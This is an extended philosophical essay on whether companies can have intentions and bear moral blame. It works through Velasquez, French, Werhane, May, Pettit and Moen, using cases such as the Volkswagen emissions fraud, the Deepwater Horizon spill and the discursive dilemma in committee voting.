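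People who make a prescriptive ascription intend only that others treat the company in a certain way. When lawyers enter a guilty plea to fraud on a company's behalf, they intend everyone to treat the company as having meant to deceive, but they need not have meant to deceive anyone themselves. So the company's intention is not borrowed from theirs, though it may look more like a borrowed one because people confer it.

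### Does an intention need a conscious mind?

Velasquez calls these intentions as-if because he thinks that mental states are essentially connected with consciousness and that only biological individuals are conscious. He later extended this argument to AI. Functionalists disagree. They think a state is an intention because it arises from beliefs and wants, settles a course of action, and guides behavior until the action is done or given up. What the state is made of does not matter, so a chip maker's production schedule might qualify.

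Pettit, who holds a similar view, counts companies, but not unincorporated groups, as agents in a straightforward sense. Functionalists can use this contrast to answer the housing market example. Families looking for a house have no shared plan, whereas people in a company constantly adjust their plans to one another's and try to correct the result when it goes wrong.

In a well-known objection to functionalism from the 1970s, the philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China exchanging radio signals in the pattern of the nerve cells in a brain. Most people find it absurd that the whole country would thereby feel pain. The example seems to give Velasquez only limited help, because functionalism is weakest on feelings, and intending seems to depend less on them. Somebody who intends to see the dentist on Thursday still intends it while asleep. Velasquez could reply, as Searle does, that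 the sleeper's intention counts because the sleeper could wake up and become aware of it, which a company can never do. This reply is consistent, but it rests on a general theory of the mind that functionalists reject.

A better argument against the functionalists applies to companies in particular. A company already contains conscious people, and their beliefs and intentions may explain everything it does. If we knew what each of the hundred or more employees believed and wanted, there would be nothing left about the false records for an intention of National Semiconductor's to explain. We could not explain a person's behavior in this way, because brain cells have no beliefs to appeal to. (Pettit's main reply concerns groups that reach decisions none of their members supports.)

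French revised his theory in the mid-1990s. According to Goto, he began calling companies actors instead of persons, because whether something can act does not depend on how much it resembles a human being. He also dropped the view that an intention is just a desire and a belief. He had concluded that, on that view, a company's intentions would be either a metaphor or the desires and beliefs of the humans involved, which is close to what Velasquez had argued.

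French then turned to Bratman's theory of planning. For Bratman, someone who intends to fly to Boston on Friday has adopted part of a plan. The plan leaves details to fill in, such as how to get to the airport. It rules out whatever conflicts with it, such as dinner at home that evening, and the traveler does not reconsider it without some reason. French thought that companies mostly do this kind of planning, and the theory does seem to fit them better than the older account. Gulf Oil certainly has plans, though whether it has desires is debatable. If a chip maker has promised to deliver by June, the people who schedule its work will reject any option that would miss the date, even though many of them had no say in the promise.

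But Goto points out that Bratman did not mean plans to replace desires and beliefs. Plans give people a framework for weighing their desires and beliefs, so French still has to explain what a company weighs. Velasquez and French's other critics took no notice of the change, and the 2003 paper cites only work by French from 1985 or earlier. Velasquez would probably have replied that a written plan has only derived intentionality, and that a plan people are carrying out is in their minds. This reply works well for the chip fraud, since the fraud was presumably not part of any production schedule.

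### Gustav and the defeat devices

Bratman has since applied his planning theory to institutions. As Strudler describes it, people outside an organization's rule-setting core act on reasons that the core supplies, such as having to do a job to get paid. Strudler tests this account with an imaginary arborist, Gustav, who trims trees for Volkswagen as an employee. Volkswagen then outsources the work to Gustav's new firm, and he goes on trimming the same trees for much the same reasons. If acting on such reasons makes someone part of the company, Gustav is still part of it as a contractor.

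Bratman also requires that members cooperate with the company's rules and face pressure to accept its authority or drop out. This fits a marketing manager, who negotiates budgets and helps decide what the company should do. Strudler doubts that it fits someone who installs seats. That person may ask the personnel office about benefits, but Gustav the contractor also has to deal with company offices, namely the security desk and the finance office, and nobody counts him as a member.

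For this reason Strudler thinks that any group agent in the emissions fraud consisted of managers and the engineers they enlisted. In 2000 he and William Laufer argued that some people's status in an organization makes their actions and intentions the organization's. Strudler now rejects this view, but reports that he has not persuaded Laufer to reject it. He also declines to identify Volkswagen with its managers, because blaming the company would then add nothing to blaming them.

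This position is narrower than Velasquez's, since it allows that a group can have an intention. It may still require too much of the seat installers. When a person lies, the liver takes no part, but we don't conclude that only the brain lied. A defender of French could say that a company likewise acts through some of its parts. Strudler would ask what we gain by saying so. One might answer that the company has the money to compensate victims, but Strudler would let the compensation come from company funds anyway, because he thinks shareholders accept such risks when they invest.

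Under Velasquez's approach, the people responsible at Volkswagen have a different role from those responsible at National Semiconductor. At National Semiconductor, operators ignored testing procedures that others had designed. At Volkswagen, engineers designed the deception itself at management's direction. Nobody could design a defeat device, which cheats an emissions test, without knowing that it would mislead the testers. The engineers had a specific intention and carried it out through the cars. Velasquez can blame them without changing his view, because they helped bring about the fraud by designing the device.

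### When nobody knew

Both frauds involved people who meant to deceive, so they are easy to reconcile with the claim that only members intend. Velasquez also considers wrongs that no member of the company knew about, and he concludes that they are accidents.

Suppose National Semiconductor had shipped untested chips because of a misunderstanding. The night shift believed that the day shift ran the tests, and stamped each box "cleared", meaning only that it could move on. A clerk took the stamp to mean that the chips had passed and filled in the records accordingly. Every record would be false, though no one would have lied. It seems right to call this an accident, and French could agree, since no company plan or policy included selling untested chips.

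The word "accident" is less apt if the arrangement lasts. Suppose that managers pay a bonus for fast shipping, nobody asks what the stamp means, and the same thing happens every month for three years while profits rise. This regularity is still no good reason to speak of an intention, since rush-hour traffic is just as regular. But "accident" suggests that nobody is at fault, and whoever set up the bonus and never asked why shipping had become so fast may have been negligent. Velasquez's 1983 argument left negligence out. If we consider it, the designers are among the first people to question, even though they did not intend what happened.

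Knowledge does not guarantee intention either. Another of the *Mercury News* headlines from June 1984 was "2 Workers Tried to Stop the Cheating". Two such workers in the imaginary plant with the misunderstood stamp might notice that nobody is testing the chips and write to a supervisor, who never reads the letter. The only members who know that the records are false would then be the two trying to correct them. Because they know, the false records are no longer an accident by Velasquez's standard, yet no member of the company intends them.

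## The Deepwater Horizon oil spill: Werhane's account of secondary actions

Eleven workers died in the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, and the oil ruined property and livelihoods around the Gulf of Mexico. The Korean firm Hyundai had built the drilling rig, Transocean owned and operated it, and BP leased it. Thousands of people at these firms and their subcontractors contributed to its construction and safety measures. Nobody wanted the spill, but few people thought that this settled the question of blame.

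The business ethicist Patricia Werhane uses the spill in *Corporate Moral Agency and the Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2015) to explain why it is convenient for the law to treat companies as persons. Nobody could track down everyone at fault, so we hold BP responsible and, secondarily, Transocean. In the article, she also restates the theory of how companies act from her 1985 book, *Persons, Rights, and Corporations*. She does not apply that theory to the spill, and she might not accept every step of the application that follows.

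### Primary and secondary actions

In Werhane's terms, someone who signs a contract or closes a valve performs a primary action. People can choose to do such things and then do them. A company can do neither by itself. When a manager signs the lease for a rig, we ascribe the signing to BP because the manager acts on BP's behalf and in line with its goals and policies. BP's leasing of the rig is a secondary action. (The term was not new. The philosopher David Copp had published a paper called *Collective actions and secondary actions* (1979).)

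French could say much the same about the lease, but he finds the intention in the company's policies. Werhane replies that a company's decision structure resembles a mind only because many individual and group decisions went into it. She puts the company's "intentions" in quotation marks and describes them as outcomes of what human agents do. She accepts calling a company an intentional system, as Dennett called the chess computer. A company's mission, its culture and its managers' shared picture of how the business works all originated with people, even though they may seem to control the company.

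This works well for the lease, which somebody intended BP to sign, but not for the spill. The people who built and ran the rig presumably had thousands of intentions, such as to finish a weld or to follow a test procedure, but none of them intended to pour oil into the Gulf. If a company's intentions are outcomes of human ones, BP didn't intend it either. The same follows from French's early theory, unless BP had a policy that the spill served. So if anything about the spill belongs to no designer or operator, it would have to be responsibility rather than an intention.

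French did have a looser standard for harms that nobody intended. According to Garrett, French illustrated it with Hamlet, who stabs through a curtain at someone he takes to be the king and kills Polonius. Hamlet did not intend to kill an innocent man, but he didn't check, so he was willing to have one killed. French thought that companies can be accountable in this way too. Garrett objects that it is hard to establish what a person is willing to have happen, and harder still for a company. To find out whether BP was willing to risk a spill, an investigator would have to ask what its managers knew and tolerated, and so would again be examining people.

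### Blame that stays with the company

Werhane counts Velasquez among those who regard a company as a mere collection of individuals, a view she thinks is partly correct. She agrees with him that people supply the intentions and make all the movements. Velasquez holds that members cause every corporate act, so he blames the members who acted knowingly. But Werhane thinks many corporate acts are non-distributive, meaning we can ascribe them to the company but cannot always divide them among the people involved. Just as someone can enjoy a stew but dislike every ingredient in it, a company's conduct might be wrong although no one's contribution was.

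Werhane's main example in 1985 was the telephone company AT&T. Garrett says that before 1973 the company advertised its low-paid operator jobs only under "Help Wanted - Women" and steered men towards jobs that could lead to management. It never admitted discrimination, but it paid $15 million to 15,000 people who had "possibly" suffered from it. Werhane suggested that such a policy can take shape almost anonymously, as a proposal passes from committee to committee and each changes very little of what it inherits. The outcome could be immoral even though it came from "a series of blameless primary actions".

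Werhane concluded that responsibility belongs both to the people who make and carry out a company's policies and to the policies themselves. In a passage of the 1985 book that Santora quotes in *Moral Individualism or Moral Collectivism*, she says that a company is "not morally autonomous" but that we should hold it responsible for acts within its control when it could have acted otherwise.

One can consistently trace an intention to one party and hold another responsible. If a consultant draws up a plan to cut the maintenance budget and a manager adopts it, the plan comes from the consultant, but the manager has to answer for it because the manager could have judged the plan and turned it down. On Werhane's view, a company has no judgment apart from that of its people, so she needs some other reason to hold the company partly responsible.

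Ignorance is one possible reason. Werhane says of disasters like the spill that sometimes we just do not know who all the culprits are. This is a good reason to sue BP, but it shows only that we can't divide the responsibility, which could still be divisible among individuals even if no investigator ever identifies them all. The philosopher Burleigh Wilkins makes this point about the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in *Terrorism and Collective Responsibility* (1992). The philosopher David Cooper had argued that the American military system bore some responsibility beyond that of the individual soldiers and officers. Wilkins asks how anyone can know this before working out every individual's share.

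Werhane's remark about unknown culprits concerns the law, and Garrett reports that she rejects practical arguments of this kind as support for her moral claim. That claim has to hold even if an investigator knows what everybody on the rig and in the offices did, knew and could have done.

### Garrett's attempt to share out the rest

Garrett accepts that companies are moral agents of a kind, but argues that we could in principle return all of their responsibility to individuals. He says that people who joined AT&T later did not start the discrimination but can be blamed for going along with it. The civil rights movement had been active since the 1950s, and each year it became harder to overlook what was wrong with the job advertisements. Garrett suspects that some managers saw this clearly and kept quiet to stay on good terms with their colleagues.

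He treats a plane crash in the same way. In March 1974 a DC-10 built by McDonnell-Douglas crashed near Paris because of defective doors. Three inspectors' stamps on the work records falsely indicated that the doors had been modified. French blamed lax inspection procedures and concluded that the responsibilities of individuals did not "add up to" responsibility for the crash. Garrett points out that two of the inspectors denied having used their stamps to certify the doors. Either the inspectors lied or their superiors passed the plane without checking. The buyer, Turkish Airlines, wanted its planes flying within twelve weeks, when airlines usually took about two years to introduce such a jet, so a manager might have had reason not to check. The victims' families settled their lawsuits before trial, and their lawyers never fully established what had happened. That may be part of the reason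 the individual responsibilities seem not to add up.

Garrett also explains why they can seem not to add up even when the facts are known. He uses Aristotle's word *akrasia*, which means acting against one's better judgment. A manager who insists that a project must break even has implied, perhaps without noticing, that improper means are acceptable if nothing else will work. Colleagues share this attitude and have excuses ready for it, though they may be entirely scrupulous at home. Each lapse is small, but a large organization with powerful technology can combine many of them into a harm that otherwise only a vicious person could have caused.

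This seems right, though incomplete. If a driver glances at a phone and hits a cyclist, the harm is far greater than the fault, but we don't look for a second culprit to explain the difference. The size of the spill is therefore no evidence that BP bears any blame beyond that of its people.

Werhane's answer, which Garrett quotes, is that unless we hold policies and practices liable as well as individuals, the practices will continue after the individuals have been punished. They probably would, but this is a reason to correct the practices, not to blame them, just as we would correct a recipe that kept producing salty soup after the cook had gone. Garrett compares policies to virtues and vices. A vice may explain why someone acted badly, but we blame the person who has it.

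His most general argument is that French's redescriptions also work in reverse. Since neither French nor Werhane believes that companies are more real than people, we can redescribe a company's act as the acts of its people. If so, the company's knowledge and its ability to do otherwise cannot exceed those of its people taken collectively, so it can't incur any blame that is not also theirs.

Much depends on what "taken collectively" means. Suppose a technician on a rig knows that a seal is worn, and a planner on shore knows that next week's work will put unusual pressure on it. Taken collectively, they know that the seal may fail. Neither knows this individually, so each has a decent excuse, but the company has a much weaker one if both reports were in its files.

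The principle behind this example comes from Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). He argues that a company can be fully fit to be held responsible when its members are not, because they may have excuses that the company lacks. For him, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a significant choice, can recognize the relative value of the options, and can choose on that basis. He thinks organized groups routinely meet these conditions.

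Garrett would ask who arranged things so that the two reports were never brought together. Often someone did, and that person was negligent. Garrett could not redistribute responsibility to individuals if several people had each designed a sensible part of the reporting system and nobody could reasonably have been expected to spot the gap between the parts. But Garrett could then reply that if no individual could have been expected to prevent the harm, it is difficult to see how the company could have been.

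Pettit can answer that the company had both reports and the means to compare them. This answer treats the company as an agent that ought to have been paying attention, which Pettit believes it is. Werhane can't say so as easily, since according to Garrett she called companies fictions in 1985. The best reply to Garrett therefore fits Pettit's theory better than Werhane's.

### Acting through other people

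Werhane's theory is close to that of the philosopher Larry May, who describes companies as vicarious agents. Acting vicariously means acting through somebody to whom one has delegated the task. A homeowner who authorizes a lawyer to sell a house sells it vicariously, but could have sold it in person, whereas a company can act only through others.

May goes further than Werhane on intention. In *The Morality of Groups* (1987), he argues that a board's procedures combine and change the intentions of its directors. The directors may agree on a policy that none of them wanted before the meeting, and May infers that the company's intent does not reduce to theirs. Wilkins offers a more ordinary explanation. Two powerful directors each see that they won't get everything they want, so they accept a compromise, and from then on they intend it. The fact that they didn't intend it before the meeting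 is no reason to attribute the intention to the company. The same point counts against French's argument about founders whose bargaining produces aims that none of them began with, at least while those founders are still in charge.

May's account of blame is more useful for the spill, because it concerns negligence. He holds that a company is vicariously negligent for a member's harmful act if two conditions are met:

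- A corporate decision gave the member a general authority that led to the harmful act or made it easier.
- Other appropriate members failed to take precautions, although they could have taken them and could reasonably have predicted the harm.

Under this test, a company is not criminally responsible if its senior managers were not negligent. Applying the test to BP would mean determining what authority its employees had and which managers should have foreseen the danger. The test would need some adjustment because it refers to members of the company, and many people on the rig worked for Transocean or subcontractors.

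An investigator could apply the whole test without asking what the company intended. Its conditions are a grant of authority, an employee's act and some managers' carelessness, and a reductionist can accept all of these. Wilkins notices a related difficulty about punishment. May wants to punish the negligent officers and not the company. It seems harsh to punish them for the company's guilty state of mind if it is distinct from theirs, but if we punish them only for their own carelessness, it is unclear why we needed to establish the company's state of mind. May could reply that we need it to describe their carelessness, which was a failure to stop something that the company was doing. This removes the unfairness, but the company's intention then plays very little part in the account.

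Rönnegard (2015), in *Corporate Autonomy*, raises a doubt about the vicarious model itself. The homeowner wanted to sell the house before the lawyer acted, so for a company to stand in the homeowner's place, it would need its own intentions with which to direct the people who act for it. Rönnegard denies that it can have them. He thinks a moral agent must be autonomous, which involves being able to have desires about one's own desires and not merely react to them. Like Velasquez, he points out that employees decide whether to follow a policy. May can point to the original stockholders, who set up the company and delegated its first powers. But then the stockholders did the authorizing, and it is hard to see what the company added.

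This criticism weakens French's account more than Werhane's, since she never claimed that companies are autonomous. Her defenders could also settle for less autonomy than Rönnegard demands. In *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis*, Botting (2011) defends Copp's view that a group can be an agent in its own right in a fairly weak sense. Botting argues that this view is compatible with explaining group actions in terms of individuals, and with our usual views about individual responsibility.

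Werhane's condition that the company could have acted otherwise may only need to hold in a weak sense. A football team could have defended a corner better even if no single player could have prevented the goal, because the players could have arranged themselves differently. We can then say that the team defended badly, though perhaps no player made a mistake. BP could have acted otherwise in the same sense. But "the team defended badly" criticizes how the players worked together, and it isn't obvious that anyone deserves moral blame for that. Werhane wants to say that companies sometimes deserve moral blame.

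It is also unclear which company Werhane would ascribe the secondary action to. Wilkins had the same problem with My Lai, where "the system" might have meant the army in Vietnam, the American military in general or the political leadership that directed it. Hyundai, Transocean and BP each had their own managers and procedures. If the danger came from the interaction between different firms' sensible procedures, then no single firm's policies were at fault, and the three firms had no common decision structure to which Werhane could ascribe a secondary action.

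Somebody would still have to compensate the people on the Gulf. Garrett separates being responsible for a harm from being liable to pay for it, and argues that those who join a company accept the risk of inheriting its moral debts. Someone who joined BP the year after the spill might reasonably earn less because of it, even though they are not to blame.

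## A committee that decides what every member rejects

A committee can follow a sensible rule, with every member voting honestly, and still adopt a plan that every member thinks it should reject. Philosophers who believe that groups have minds of their own rely heavily on such cases. Unlike an accidental oil spill, a committee's decision to spend money seems to require that somebody meant to spend it, just as the three executives at Gulf Oil plainly meant to join the cartel.

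### The vote on the wiring

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines an employee-owned company whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They have agreed to consider three questions: whether the danger is serious, whether the safety measure would work, and whether they could bear the loss of pay. Each employee should favor the plan if they answer yes to all three and oppose it otherwise. Three employees answer as follows.

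| Question | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes (2–1) |
| Would the measure work? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes (2–1) |
| Is the loss of pay bearable? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes (2–1) |
| Should we give up the pay rise? | No | No | No | No (3–0) |

The plan loses by three votes to none if the chair holds a vote on it directly, but it passes if the chair holds a vote on each of the three questions and derives the decision from the results. Pettit calls a vote on the plan conclusion-centered and a vote on the three questions premise-centered.

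None of the employees has reasoned badly. Each rejects only one premise, and each a different one, so every premise has two supporters but nobody accepts all three. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already found a similar pattern in courts. Suppose one judge thinks that the defendant caused the injury but owed the victim no duty of care, another thinks that the defendant owed a duty but did not cause the injury, and a third accepts both points. A majority then supports each ground for liability, but only the third judge would hold the defendant liable. In Pettit's example, which has three premises, not even one employee supports the conclusion.

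Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' opinions on every question, or it can ensure that its own opinions are consistent, but it cannot be certain of doing both.

A group that votes only on practical proposals, and never on the reasons for them, will still run into the problem before long, because its old decisions become premises for new ones. Suppose an insurer asks whether the danger is serious, and in January the employees vote that it is. In March they vote that a certain device works, and in May that they could bear a pay cut of a certain size. In June somebody proposes giving up that much pay to buy the device. All of them may oppose this, although it follows from their earlier votes. They can accept the proposal or reverse one of their earlier findings. Either way, the group will officially hold at least one opinion that most of its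 members do not.

### Depending on the members without matching them

Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, sets out their theorem before attacking the conclusion they draw from it. When the questions before a group are logically connected, no procedure can meet all four of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for any consistent opinions the members may have.
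- Collective rationality: it gives the group a complete and consistent set of opinions.
- Anonymity: every member's opinions count equally.
- Systematicity: the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

A group could give up completeness and require a larger majority. The inconsistent set in the wiring case has four parts: the danger is serious, the measure works, the loss is bearable, and the company should keep the pay rise. Suppose more than three-quarters of a group accepted each part. Fewer than a quarter would then reject each, so those who rejected at least one part could not make up the whole group. At least one person would therefore accept all four, which no consistent person can do. A threshold above three-quarters thus prevents this inconsistency. But among three people it amounts to unanimity,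 and A, B and C would have no official view on whether the danger is serious. List and Pettit think groups under such a rule would too often fail to reach a view. They prefer to give up systematicity, so that the group's answer to one question can depend on its answers to others, as it does with the show of hands.

Anyone who knows the nine answers to the three questions, and knows that the chair will use a show of hands, can work out what the group will decide. Knowing only that all three members oppose the plan is not enough, because it fails if they all think the device is useless but passes if each opposes it for a different reason. In this sense, the group's decision depends on its members' attitudes but need not match their view of the plan.

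Whether the group favors or opposes the plan also depends on its procedure, even if the members' opinions stay the same. Besides the two procedures Pettit discusses, a group could use a rule that picks the consistent set of answers that differs least from the members' own. Accepting the plan and all three premises would differ from each employee's answers in two places, for a total of six. Adopting A's answers would differ from B's and C's in two places each, for a total of four. Adopting B's or C's also gives a total of four. Under this rule, the group therefore rejects the plan, though it needs a tie-breaker to settle which premise to reject.

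List and Pettit infer that such a group is an agent in its own right. Pettit describes the way such groups have minds as "starkly discontinuous with the mentality of their members", though he denies that this requires any collective consciousness. He requires fairly little of an agent. In the essay on conversable corporations, he describes a small robot that rolls around a table and sets fallen bottles upright. It counts as an agent because it has a purpose, represents its surroundings fairly reliably, and acts on its purpose according to those representations. A company can do all this, and it can also speak for itself through people its rules authorize.

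Because the group can speak for itself, the employees have a reason to care whether its opinions are consistent. Suppose their spokesperson tells an electrical supplier that the company intends to buy the device. If the company backs out, it can say that it changed its mind, but not that the spokesperson misread its mind, because the spokesperson was making a commitment, not reporting a survey of employees. Other businesses would not deal for long with a group whose commitments contradicted one another.

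### Who meant to spend the money?

A, B and C each meant to answer three questions truthfully. None of them meant the company to give up the pay rise, and all three thought doing so would be a mistake. Suppose a lawyer wrote the voting rule ten years earlier and had no opinion about the wiring. Then no designer or operator had a specific intention that the company adopt the plan. But all of them may have had a procedural intention. The lawyer intended the company's decisions to follow from reasons that majorities accept, and the employees intended to let the show of hands settle the matter.

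The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has used a case like this against individualism. His three judges must decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the court followed due process. Their votes fall into the same pattern as the employees' votes, so the court convicts although each judge thinks the defendant not guilty. Ludwig (2017), in *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form*, reconstructs part of the argument roughly as follows:

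1. The court convicts the defendant intentionally.
2. None of the judges intends the conviction.
3. Nobody can convict someone unintentionally.
4. So none of the judges is an agent of the conviction, and the court's act cannot consist in what the judges do.

Ludwig believes that what a committee does consists in what its members do. On his account, "we lifted the piano" has two meanings. Competitors in a strongman contest might use it to say that each of them lifted the piano alone. People who lifted it together mean that there was a single lifting, to which each of them and nobody else directly contributed. "The three judges convicted the defendant" has the second kind of meaning. It does not imply that any one judge convicted the defendant, just as someone who laid a single brick cannot say, "I built the Great Wall of China."

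He also points out that "find guilty" is ambiguous. A judge who finds a defendant not guilty after studying the evidence has formed an opinion, whereas a court that finds a defendant guilty has performed an official act, which no member of a three-judge panel can perform alone. The same ambiguity makes the wiring case sound more paradoxical than it is. The employees reject the plan in that they think it unwise, but none of them has rejected it on the company's behalf.

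Ludwig's most important move is to deny line 2. Before voting, each judge intends that the three of them will convict if majorities say yes on all three points, and acquit otherwise. When the majorities do say yes, each judge intends that the three of them convict. That intention does not conflict with the judge's own opinion of the evidence, and we need no further agent to supply it.

The answer explains how a decision is carried out better than how it is made. Once the chair counts the hands on the last question, the company has decided to adopt the plan. A can intend that the company adopt it only after seeing the count, so this intention comes after the decision and cannot have produced it. Before the count, A intended only to go along with whatever the votes implied. Ludwig can reply that three raised hands amount to a decision only because of this earlier, conditional intention. That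 seems right, but the intention was to follow a procedure and did not favor the plan over the pay rise.

A coin toss has the same structure. Suppose Ben and a friend toss a coin to decide who pays for dinner, and Ben loses. We can say that his friend then intends that Ben pay, but it would be odd to give that intention as the reason Ben pays rather than the friend. The reason is that Ben lost the toss. Likewise, we need the votes and the rule to explain why the company bought the device. List and Pettit offer the shorter explanation that the company thought the danger serious, the device effective and the cost bearable. Nobody in the company thought all three, but the explanation accurately describes the company's official reasons and is useful to anyone who has to deal with the company.

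Ludwig also assumes that the members all share the intention to carry out the procedure. Suppose C attends meetings only for the pay, answers the chair's questions honestly, and doesn't care what happens next. C may intend only to answer the questions, but the company has still decided. It may be enough that some members want the rule to settle the matter and the others go along with it, much as Bratman allows that people outside an organization's core need only conform to its rules.

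Ludwig's analysis explains what we mean when we say that several people did something together. It does not prove that companies have no intentions, because it leaves open whether a company is also an individual agent. Himmelreich also appeals to Block's example of the people of China acting as the nerve cells of one brain. Ludwig grants, for the sake of argument, that such a system would have a mind, but replies that it would then be an individual agent. A sentence about its actions would no more be about the Chinese citizens than a sentence about Ludwig's actions is about his molecules. Strudler notes that Ludwig has a separate argument, from 2007, about whether companies are such agents, in which he holds that we have no theoretical reason to postulate anything beyond a corporation's members.

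### Members who can see the result coming

A thinks the danger is serious but expects the device to fail. If A nevertheless votes no on whether the danger is serious, that premise loses two to one and the employees keep their pay rise. B and C could block the plan in a similar way. They do not need to know how the others will vote, because under this rule a no on any question can only make the plan less likely to pass.

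Moen thinks that List and Pettit's argument fails once we account for such behavior. His example is a committee deciding whether to give tenure to a junior academic, who must be both a good researcher and a good teacher. One member thinks the candidate is both, another thinks only the research is good, and the third thinks only the teaching is. Moen considers a premise-centered rule, a conclusion-centered rule and the rule based on the smallest difference. If the members care most about the outcome, they vote so that the committee refuses tenure under all three rules. If they care most about the reasons, it grants tenure under all three. The result therefore depends on the members' preferences and not on the rule, which was supposed to give the group a mind of its own.

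Strategic voting can give a group an official position that most or even all of its members reject. If A keeps a hand down, the company will officially hold that the danger is not serious, although two of its three members believe that it is. In another of Moen's examples, all three members of a political party's policy committee believe that greenhouse gases warm the planet. Two of them oppose cutting emissions, and they vote against every premise to make sure the party does not support cuts. The party then officially denies that greenhouse gases warm the planet. Moen argues that we can make sense of this only by looking at what the members were trying to do, not by treating the party as a rational agent with beliefs of its own.

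Like the company's plan, the party's denial of global warming is an official position that no member agrees with. But two members meant the party to take it, as a means of blocking a policy. So the fact that no member agrees with a group's position does not show that nobody intended it. To know whether anyone did, we have to find out why people voted as they did.

We also have to ask who chose the procedure. *Collective agency and positive political theory* (Moen 2023) defends political scientists such as Kenneth Shepsle, who calls the US Congress a "they", not an "it". It discusses the French constituent assembly of 1789–1791, which had to choose between one legislative chamber and two. Reactionaries and moderates thought that two chambers would make the new regime more stable. Moderates and radicals wanted it to be stable. Only the moderates held both views and wanted two chambers, so when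 the assembly voted directly on the outcome, it chose one. Had it voted on the two premises and drawn the conclusion, it would have chosen two. Someone who controlled the agenda and knew everyone's opinions would therefore put only the outcome to a vote if he were a reactionary, and only the premises if he were a moderate.

A chair who wants the safety device could do the same at the company. If the chair works out how A, B and C will answer and therefore calls for a show of hands on the premises, the chair specifically intends the company to adopt the plan. Every voter would still reject the plan, but the intention behind the decision would be the chair's, not the company's. The case is a problem for reductionists only if whoever chose the rule did not know what it would lead to, as with the lawyer ten years earlier.

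Moen recognizes that his argument depends on how people actually vote. He cites a theorem implying that when questions are logically connected, any reasonably responsive procedure short of dictatorship gives somebody an opportunity to gain by voting untruthfully, but it does not imply that people will take the opportunity. List and Pettit suggest encouraging a culture in which members approve of one another's honesty. Moen replies that this works only if members know one another's real opinions, want one another's approval, and disapprove of strategic voting. He thinks they are unlikely to disapprove of it when it gets most of them what they want. But he grants that if members did come to value honesty for its own sake, the group would control its own attitudes and we would have to treat it as an agent.

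That is a large concession. Many people answer honestly when a colleague asks whether a wire is dangerous, and some would think it shameful not to. Strategic voting is also much harder when the premises come up separately. When the employees vote on the danger in January because the insurer has asked about it, A doesn't know that the result will affect a pay rise in June, and so has no reason to misrepresent A's own view. In June the members can still reverse one of their findings if the proposal comes back to them, but if a purchasing officer simply applies the findings, they may learn of the decision only when their pay stays the same.

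### A point of view that nobody holds

By adopting the plan, the company officially accepts that the danger is serious, that the device works and that the loss is bearable, though no employee believes all three. This combination may still affect later decisions. For example, a maintenance manager might turn down a cheap repair because "we regard the danger as serious", and a year later the treasurer might propose another sacrifice of the same size because "we found the last one bearable".

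The philosopher Kendy Hess thinks a company's structure can in this way hold a point of view that no member shares. A point of view here is a set of commitments about what is true and what is worth doing that guides the company's conduct. Pettit credits Hess with observing that such a structure may be spread across a wide network of smaller ones, so the point of view need not be in any one office or set of minutes. Hess (2025), in *Corporate Moral Responsibility vs. Corporate Social Responsibility*, treats what firms owe other people as essentially a question of moral responsibility. If a company has a point of view, it is at least a candidate for having obligations of its own.

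A reductionist will say that the minutes have only derived intentionality, like a shopping list, and that the manager and the treasurer are the ones who act on them. Hess can answer that the manager may privately think the wiring is safe, in which case the refusal depends on the company's opinion and not the manager's. But the manager does believe that the company has taken this position and that the job requires respecting it, and these beliefs are enough to explain what the manager does. Similarly, a child can keep two toy soldiers apart because they are "enemies", even though neither soldier has an enemy.

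The comparison with the toy soldiers is not quite fair to Hess, because a soldier's supposed opinion does not respond to evidence as a company's official view does. If an inspector reports that the wiring is sound, the employees will vote again, and the company's view will probably change. This matters to Pettit because he thinks an agent must represent its surroundings fairly reliably, as his robot example illustrates. On both accounts, one surprising vote is therefore weak evidence of a group mind. A long record of a company revising its commitments and keeping them consistent is better evidence, even if every revision can also be explained by what particular people did.

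*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* proposes a test for group minds at the US Supreme Court. Sometimes a majority of the justices supports a rationale, while only a minority accepts a premise that the Court has stated. If later cases give the premise as much weight as the rationale, the paper takes this to imply that the Court has a mind of its own. Less weight would favor reducing the Court's views to those of its majority. Equal weight doesn't seem to show that much, because later judges might follow the premise because their profession requires them to treat it as the Court's view, which Velasquez would call a prescriptive ascription. Unequal weight wouldn't help the reductionist much either, since it might show only that later judges count votes when deciding how far to trust an earlier court.

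### What a procedural intention is enough for

Procedural intentions help establish the causal claim that people cause every corporate act, which List and Pettit never denied. The employees raised their hands, and the plan passed because enough of them accepted that a show of hands would settle it.

They are not enough for the design claim, that the structure's aims are its designers' aims. The lawyer wanted decisions that follow from reasons, and had no aim concerning wires or pay. If the lawyer counts as having intended "whatever the rule yields", then the lawyer intended every decision the company will ever make, including those the lawyer would have hated. A defender of the claim could dismiss the chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early as a side effect. The company's decision to buy the device is harder to dismiss, because the voting rule exists to produce decisions.

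On the no-intention claim, procedural intentions defeat one argument for group intentions but don't show that there are none. The argument is that somebody must have intended the plan and no member did, so the company did. It fails because a committee can decide on purpose without anyone having aimed at what it decides. A reductionist who denies that the company intended anything needs another premise, such as Velasquez's view that intentions require consciousness or Moen's view that individuals' motives explain everything worth explaining.

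The claim about blame is the most difficult. Moen (2024), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, argues that because members can vote strategically, they control which attitudes their group forms and are therefore responsible for what it does. Velasquez and the business ethicist Vikram Bhargava add that a group controlled by its members has an excuse. It would be strange to blame A for telling the truth about the danger. But A, B and C could have asked for a vote on the plan itself or changed the rule. They let the plan stand, so each of them bears some blame if it turns out badly.

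*What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* lists reasons Pettit gives why members might not be fully responsible for a harm their group does. They may be blamelessly ignorant of it, reasonably believe that they could make no difference, or be acting under pressure. None of these applies to the vote on the wiring, because the employees could see the result, any one of them could have stopped it, and nobody was pressuring them. So although Pettit's example is good for showing that a group's attitudes can differ from its members', it is a poor example of a group being to blame when its members are not.

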